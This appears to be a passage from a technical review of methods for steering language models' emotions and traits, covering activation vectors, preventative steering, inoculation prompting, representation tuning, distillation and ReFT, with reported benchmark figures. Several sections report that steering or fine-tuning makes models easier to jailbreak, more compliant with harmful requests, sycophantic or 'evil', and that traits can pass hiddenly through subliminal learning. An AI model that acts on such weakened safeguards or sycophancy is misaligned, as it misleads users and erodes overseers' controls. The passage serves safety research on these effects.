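Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B for safety, truthfulness and fairness while steering it towards joy or anger. Joy had the more surprising effects. It made the model refuse fewer restricted requests, give more usable answers to them, and become easier to jailbreak. The model also did worse on tests of stereotyping and bias, and became less careful about privacy.

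Prompting for joy also weakened safety, so a developer can't avoid the problem by using a prompt instead of a vector. Cheerfulness may make a model more inclined to go along with the user, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

Anger made the model's language more toxic but had little effect on the bias tests. It also slightly improved privacy awareness and made the model less likely to leak private information. A suggested explanation is that angry replies were shorter and more often refusals. A developer who looked only at privacy could mistake the change for a safety improvement.

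Steering towards either emotion made Llama less likely to correct a false claim in a question. For the tutoring company, this may matter more than a slight loss of fluency, because a cheerful tutor that accepts a student's mistaken assumption is worse at its main task.

Training can also weaken safety. When the researchers used SFT to make a model more neurotic, it became easier to jailbreak. Neuroticism is a personality trait, not an emotion, but this result is a reason to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning too. With vectors, the tests need to cover the highest strength the operator will allow, since a safe result at a low strength is weak evidence that a higher one is safe.

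### Fluency and obedience

Bas and Novak found that steering with vectors gave much lower-quality responses than prompting. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with vectors and about 88 with prompts, while relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with vectors and about 80 with prompts. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths well above the best one.

Their comparison also suggests that vectors suit some targets better than others. Steering matched or slightly beat prompting for personality traits, 90.8 to 87.9, but did much worse for public figures, 51.4 to 89.1. They argue that a vector can shift a general tendency but can't supply facts about Marie Curie's life. If so, emotional tone should be one of the easier targets. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, because the paper says earlier that personality traits peak lower than characters such as pirates.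 The methods section also describes a comparison with fine-tuning, but the paper reports no results for it.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared prompts, SFT and three ways of editing activations. They asked models for general text, such as a story or a description of a place, and used each method to try to make them write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots. In base models, edits that succeeded usually made the text less fluent and less relevant to the request. Prompts and SFT introduced the concept more reliably and did less damage.

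Part of the damage was repetition, as when one edited model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Such text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. SFT sometimes produced unusual but fluent descriptions with high perplexity. Across the experiments, perplexity did not correlate with a judge model's fluency ratings, which is another reason not to judge the replies in the earlier empathy experiment by their jump in perplexity.

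The number of different words divided by the total number of words was a better guide to fluency, with a correlation of 0.81. The carrot sentence has 6 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.6. Writing it twice halves the ratio to 0.3. Longer texts naturally repeat more words, so a developer should compare replies of similar length.

Braun and colleagues found that strongly steered summaries began to include invented facts that suited the requested tone before they broke down into repeated words. This happened more with sentiment than with reading level. A summary steered to be more positive could be fluent but false, so neither a fluency score nor a count of different words would catch the error.

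### Are chatbots harder to steer?

Macocco and colleagues tested four models in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Developers train instruction-tuned models, which include most chatbots, to follow requests. Vectors could introduce concepts into the base versions' output but had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned versions. When asked to imagine a world, an instruction-tuned model described one well, but without the concept the edit was meant to introduce. Edits intended to reduce toxic language still had some effect.

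Vectors can still change a chatbot's emotions. PsySET's Llama model was instruction-tuned, and vectors at two layers produced the target emotion in about three-quarters of its open-ended answers. The three models that Yong and colleagues tested were also instruction-tuned. Tone may be easier to change than subject, because a request for a story leaves the tone open but specifies a subject, which an edit about carrots must compete with. Macocco and colleagues also edited attention outputs and normalisation layers, whereas PsySET edited the residual stream directly.

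Training seems to make some emotional edits harder. The style-vector researchers chose an uncensored version of Llama 3 partly because it responded better to vectors than the standard version. In another experiment described earlier, vectors almost never produced anger or disgust in Qwen2.5-7B. But when Yong and colleagues edited that model's last layer, its anger score rose from 65.1 to 83.4 and its disgust score from 54.7 to 77.8. Their scenarios already called for the target emotion, which made the task easier, but the result suggests that choice of layer can matter as much as the model's training.

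The result in Macocco and colleagues' comparison reversed when the aim was to remove a behavior. All three kinds of edit reduced toxic language more than prompts or SFT did. Similarly, with Gemma, reassuring prompts left some outbursts and the first SFT recipe failed. But toxicity and distress are different problems, and the study didn't include DPO, the method that worked on Gemma.

### Changing the tone for one request

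An operator can change a prompt or an injection strength for a single request, but has to know when to do so. Yong and colleagues trained a small adapter that automates that decision. On 500 mental health questions, it raised Llama's score for emotional richness from 58.3 to 69.7, while completeness stayed at 76.2 and professionalism rose slightly. The comparison was with the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much a varying strength improves on a well-chosen fixed one.

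Adding a prompt can reduce the strength a steering vector needs. When Braun and colleagues steered a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move the sentiment score by 0.5. With a prompt asking for the same tone, a strength of 0.5 was enough. The benefit shrank at higher strengths, but at moderate ones the combination best balanced control and quality. For the tutoring company, a prompt could ask for cheerfulness and a weak vector could adjust it. The operator could turn both off when a student needs a serious answer.

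## Methods that combine training and editing

The tutoring company could combine a prompt with a weak vector because both act while the model runs. A developer can also add a vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, train the weights to reproduce a vector's effect, or use training to find a better edit.

Most of the evidence concerns traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. No published work appears to have tested the two best-known methods, preventative steering and representation fine-tuning, on an emotion. Results on traits may not carry over to emotions. Yong and colleagues also treat work on persona vectors as separate from the problem of generating a particular emotion.

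### Adding the unwanted trait during training

If a company fine-tunes a support chatbot on real transcripts in which the human agents gave correct answers but many sounded irritated, the model may learn the irritation along with the answers. To prevent this, the researchers who developed persona vectors proposed preventative steering in 2025. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then removes it before anyone uses the model.

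Adding the irritability vector during training can leave the model less irritable than ordinary training would, because the weights have less of the shift to learn. Suppose one number measures how irritable the model's activation is. It starts at 1, and the transcripts fit best at 5, so ordinary training raises it by 4. If the vector adds 3, the weights only have to add 1. When the developer removes the vector, the model is left at 2 instead of 5.

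If the vector adds 6, the activation overshoots to 7. Training then lowers it by 2, so removing the vector leaves the activation at −1, and the model is calmer than it was before training.

### General knowledge and new facts

The researchers tested preventative steering on training data that made models evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning followed by subtracting the same vector at run time. Both approaches reduced the traits, but run-time steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering lowered them little or not at all.

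In a follow-up, they taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, with 20 rewordings of each. Learning true facts can still encourage a model to make things up, because a new fact and an invention both lie outside what it learned before. The researchers then used each kind of steering at the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level, about 20 out of 100:

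| Training | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| None | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Preventative steering, strength 1.25 | 79% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then run-time steering, strength 2 | 37% |

Unlike preventative steering, run-time steering again reduced MMLU scores substantially. A likely reason for the lost facts is that subtracting the hallucination vector makes the model less likely to state anything it is unsure of, including what it has just learned.

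The comparison may understate how well run-time steering can work, because the researchers edited every layer. In PsySET, editing every layer had a much narrower usable range than editing a few layers, so a vector applied at one or two layers might have preserved more.

Preventative steering on harmless training data, where there was no bad trait to block, barely changed MMLU scores but reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their usual low levels to about zero. Affect could be reduced in the same way, so a company that added a sadness vector during training as a precaution might get a chatbot that could no longer sound sorry about a bereavement.

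### A vector and a prompt protect differently

Inoculation prompting takes the same approach with text. The developer starts each training example with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then drops the instruction after training. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting by training Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 evil answers. Ordinary training produced an evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Preventative steering reduced it to 33.3 and inoculation prompting to 31.6. Steering with a random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the vector's direction matters.

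The usual explanation is that the added vector or prompt accounts for the trait, so the weights have less to learn. If so, adding either one should lower the training loss. The loss fell from 3.70 to 3.36 with the prompts but rose to 3.97 with the vector at its main strength of 2.

The overshoot in the example above explains how a vector can raise the loss and still protect the model. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75. At roughly that strength, training switched from pushing activations towards evil to pushing them away. Protection kept improving at higher strengths, and the evil score fell from 63.3 at strength 1 to 2.8 at strength 9. After training at strength 2, the model's own activations lay 7.0 units lower along the evil vector than before training. They lay 2.2 units higher after inoculation prompting and 5.7 units higher after ordinary training.

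To test whether this push mattered, the researchers forced it to point away from evil throughout a shorter training run, without adding any vector. The evil score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 for a normal run. But when they cancelled the push during preventative steering, the score rose only from 23.6 to 43.2, so something other than the push provides part of the protection.

The difference between the methods is largest when a model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to be evil, then continued training it on the same data. Preventative steering left its score 61.0 points lower than ordinary training did, and inoculation prompting only 0.7 points lower. A single fixed prompt worked better than the rotating set of three they used here, but much less well than preventative steering. These results are more relevant to Gemma, which already showed distress before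 the researchers began. Someone could add a distress vector while training Gemma further, so that training counteracts it. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Both methods also suppress harmless traits that the developer did not mean to block. When the evil answers were also in capital letters, a model given ordinary training wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. That share fell to 50.8% with the vector and 54.8% with the prompts. A support chatbot trained with an irritation vector might therefore fail to learn the company's house style from the same transcripts.

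Grant and colleagues repeated their main measurements on six traits, including optimism, the closest thing to affect in these experiments. Both methods reduced optimism, but the researchers hadn't matched the methods' strengths for that trait, so the results don't show which works better.

They also found a check that takes little compute and can be run before training. It showed that adding the evil vector would make training push against sycophancy as well as evil, but adding the sycophancy vector would not make it push against evil. The results after training followed the same pattern. For overlapping emotions such as anger and disgust, this check could show whether blocking one would also block the other, though it sometimes predicted protection that turned out to be weak.

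### Effects on safety

A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a model's other behaviour is unchanged. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated preventative steering on three models and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. As the steering strength changed, MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points, but compliance moved much more.

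With the hallucination vector, the success rate of attacks fell from 91.2% to 6.3% on the larger Qwen model and from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. The training data had probably weakened refusals, and the vector may only have undone some of that damage. With the sycophancy vector, one safety test showed no change on the larger Qwen model, while another showed compliance with unsafe requests rising from 42% to 59%.

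Preventative steering also did poorly here at limiting hallucination, its main purpose. Even at the highest strength, hallucination stayed at 70% or above on every model. Grant and colleagues found a similar weakness on Qwen2.5-7B, where the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Both studies added the vector at one layer and trained on data full of made-up claims, whereas the follow-up on new facts edited every layer and trained on true statements. Either difference could explain why the follow-up worked so much better.

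Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and tested run-time steering on the original models instead of the fine-tuned ones. Their results are a good reason to repeat safety tests after preventative steering but can't show which kind of steering is better.

### Training the weights to imitate an edit

Preventative steering uses a vector to keep a trait out of the weights. Representation tuning uses one to put a trait in. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, found an honesty direction in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the model so that its activations pointed further along it. A simple version of the loss is

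L = L_SFT − λ cos(h, v)

where cos(h, v) is the cosine similarity between the activation and the vector, and λ determines how much that similarity counts. The SFT term keeps the model writing the intended answers.

Ackerman reports that the combined method had a stronger effect than run-time steering and generalised better than training on the answers alone. In an earlier version of the experiment, the tuned model was also partly resistant to later steering. This would help protect against tampering but make it harder for an operator to adjust the tone afterwards.

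If a developer used this loss to train a model to have a high calm reading, the reading would rise whether or not anything else changed. The reading would then no longer be good evidence against masking, and the developer would need a separate test, such as observing what the model does after repeated rejection.

Vector distillation copies the effect of an edit on the output. The developer runs a steered model, the teacher, and trains an unsteered copy, the student, to give each possible next token the same probability. *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights*, a blog post, sets out the loss for one token position:

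L = Σ p_teacher log(p_teacher / p_student)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. In the earlier example with two words, a joy vector at strength 1 raised the probability of "wonderful" from 27% to 60%. Before training, the student's probability for "wonderful" is 27%, and the loss is 0.24. When that probability reaches 50%, the loss is 0.02, and at 60% it is zero.

Distillation shows the student the teacher's probabilities, such as 60% for "wonderful", so each token carries more information than in SFT on the teacher's replies, which would show only the word the teacher chose. Distillation could also copy edits that a fixed bias can't reproduce, such as a cap that acts only when distress is high. The post describes the method clearly, but many of its reported results are runs of consecutive digits, such as 45.678 and 12.345, so they are poor evidence of how well the method works.

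A steered model may also pass on a trait by accident. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that has no visible connection to the text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that this is a form of vector distillation. In one experiment, a model steered to talk like a pirate wrote 100,000 sequences of numbers, and the researchers trained adapters on them. If emotion vectors can spread in the same way, filtering synthetic data for emotional words won't always be enough. It would also matter which model wrote the data and whether it was being steered.

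### Learning the edit itself

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, leaves the weights alone and trains an edit to the activations. The main version in *ReFT* (2024) is

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R defines a few directions in the activation h, and Rh gives the activation's components along them. The edit replaces those components with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Training sets R, W and b.

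Suppose R picks out the first number in h, and training has set W to (0.5, 0) and b to 0. An activation of (3, 1) becomes (1.5, 1), while (0, 1) stays the same. If the first number measured distress, this edit would halve strong distress and would not change the activation for text with no distress, such as a recipe.

On LLaMA-7B, ReFT trained about one twenty-seventh as many parameters as LoRA. It scored higher than LoRA on commonsense questions (80.2% compared with 74.7%) but lower on arithmetic (42.6% compared with 46.9%). The paper suggests that the edit's effect fades over long answers, because it changes only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. That would be a serious weakness in an eight-turn conversation. But ReFT beat LoRA at following instructions, which also involves long answers, so length can't be the whole explanation.

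ReFT usually trains on example responses with the same loss as SFT, so it could fail in the same way as the first Gemma recipe if the calm examples were full of apologies. The formula also allows a developer to train the edit with DPO instead.

A product may also need several learned edits at once, such as one for calm and another for warmth. *HEFT* (2025) describes a later variant of ReFT designed to reduce interference between skills.

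### A test on emotions

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, tested a trained edit on emotions, using a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. They started with a slow method that needs no example texts. The model answers a message, then judges its own answer by answering a question such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?" The software calculates how to change the prompt's stored keys and values to make the preferred judgement more probable, applies the change, generates a new answer and repeats.

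Running the model with edited activations took 54.6 seconds in a timing test, compared with 5.8 for the unedited model. The researchers therefore trained a small module, called a prefix controller, to reproduce the edited activations. It adds learned vectors in front of the prompt at every layer. For each emotion, they trained it on edits made for 100 prompts, keeping only the edits that had worked well.

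GPT-3.5 scored the replies, with lower scores meaning better control:

| Method | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.56 | 3.26 | 4.60 | 3.16 | 2.69 |
| Prompt | 1.14 | 2.52 | 1.73 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| Steering vector | 1.32 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 2.71 | 2.50 |
| Slow method | 1.35 | 2.90 | 3.99 | 3.14 | 2.79 |
| Prefix controller | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.11 | 2.46 | 2.19 |

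The controller did best on anger, surprise and disgust, though its lead over the prompt was tiny for anger and disgust. The prompt did far better on happiness, which gave it the best average (2.10, against 2.40 for the controller). The controller also beat the slow method it imitated on every emotion except happiness, possibly because its training data left out the failures.

In a check on toxic language, Cai and colleagues replaced the calculated change with a random vector and still searched for the best strength. Llama's toxicity score improved slightly, from 0.285 to 0.264, so much of the benefit on that task may come from trying several edits and keeping the best. They didn't report the same check for emotions.

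*Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) also combines adapters with a constraint on activations, confining emotional variation to a small set of directions during training. But it measures how well models answer questions about emotional text, so its results don't show whether the method would change a model's tone.

### What each method costs and leaves adjustable

| Method | Before deployment | At run time | What the operator can still change |
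|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | A vector and a training run for each strength tried | Nothing, if merged | The whole adapter's strength |
| Representation tuning | A vector and a training run | Nothing, if merged | The adapter's strength |
| Vector distillation | A vector, steered replies and a training run | Nothing, if merged | The adapter's strength |
| ReFT | Example responses and a training run | A small edit to a few prompt tokens | The edit, for each request |
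| Prefix controller | Slow edits for each training prompt, then a training run | About 0.03 seconds in the timing test | The controller, for each request |

The operator can scale an adapter only if it stays unmerged. With preventative steering, the adapter contains everything the model learned from the new data, so halving its strength to soften the tone would also weaken the model's knowledge of the new facts.

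Adding a vector during training takes almost no extra compute. One of Grant and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes on an H100. But each vector strength needs its own run, so searching over 13 strengths, the number Tang and colleagues tried, would take more than three hours at that rate.

Distillation with an adapter needs about as many operations per training token as DPO, because the teacher's forward pass replaces the reference model's. One copy of the model can serve as both teacher and student. The teacher runs with the steering vector on and the adapter off, and the student runs with the vector off and the adapter on. Generating the steered replies takes additional compute.

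Training a 7-billion-parameter model with ReFT on 1,000 examples took 18 minutes on an older A100 GPU, and the resulting file was about 1 MB. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats rank 4 as enough for a competitive version. At Gemma's width, a rank-4 edit would take about 86 kB per layer, eight times as much as a steering vector but far less than an adapter. A service could therefore keep hundreds of these edits in memory.

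*First-Order Steering* (2026) does the reverse, converting a trained weight change into a steering vector. It treats the vector as an approximation to the weight change, bounds the error, and gives a way to merge several weight changes while keeping the error small. The paper reports more accurate control than existing steering methods, for both single and combined behaviours. If this worked for affect, a developer could train a calm adapter with DPO, convert it, and set its strength for each conversation. The conversion should work best for adapters that add nearly the same direction to every token.
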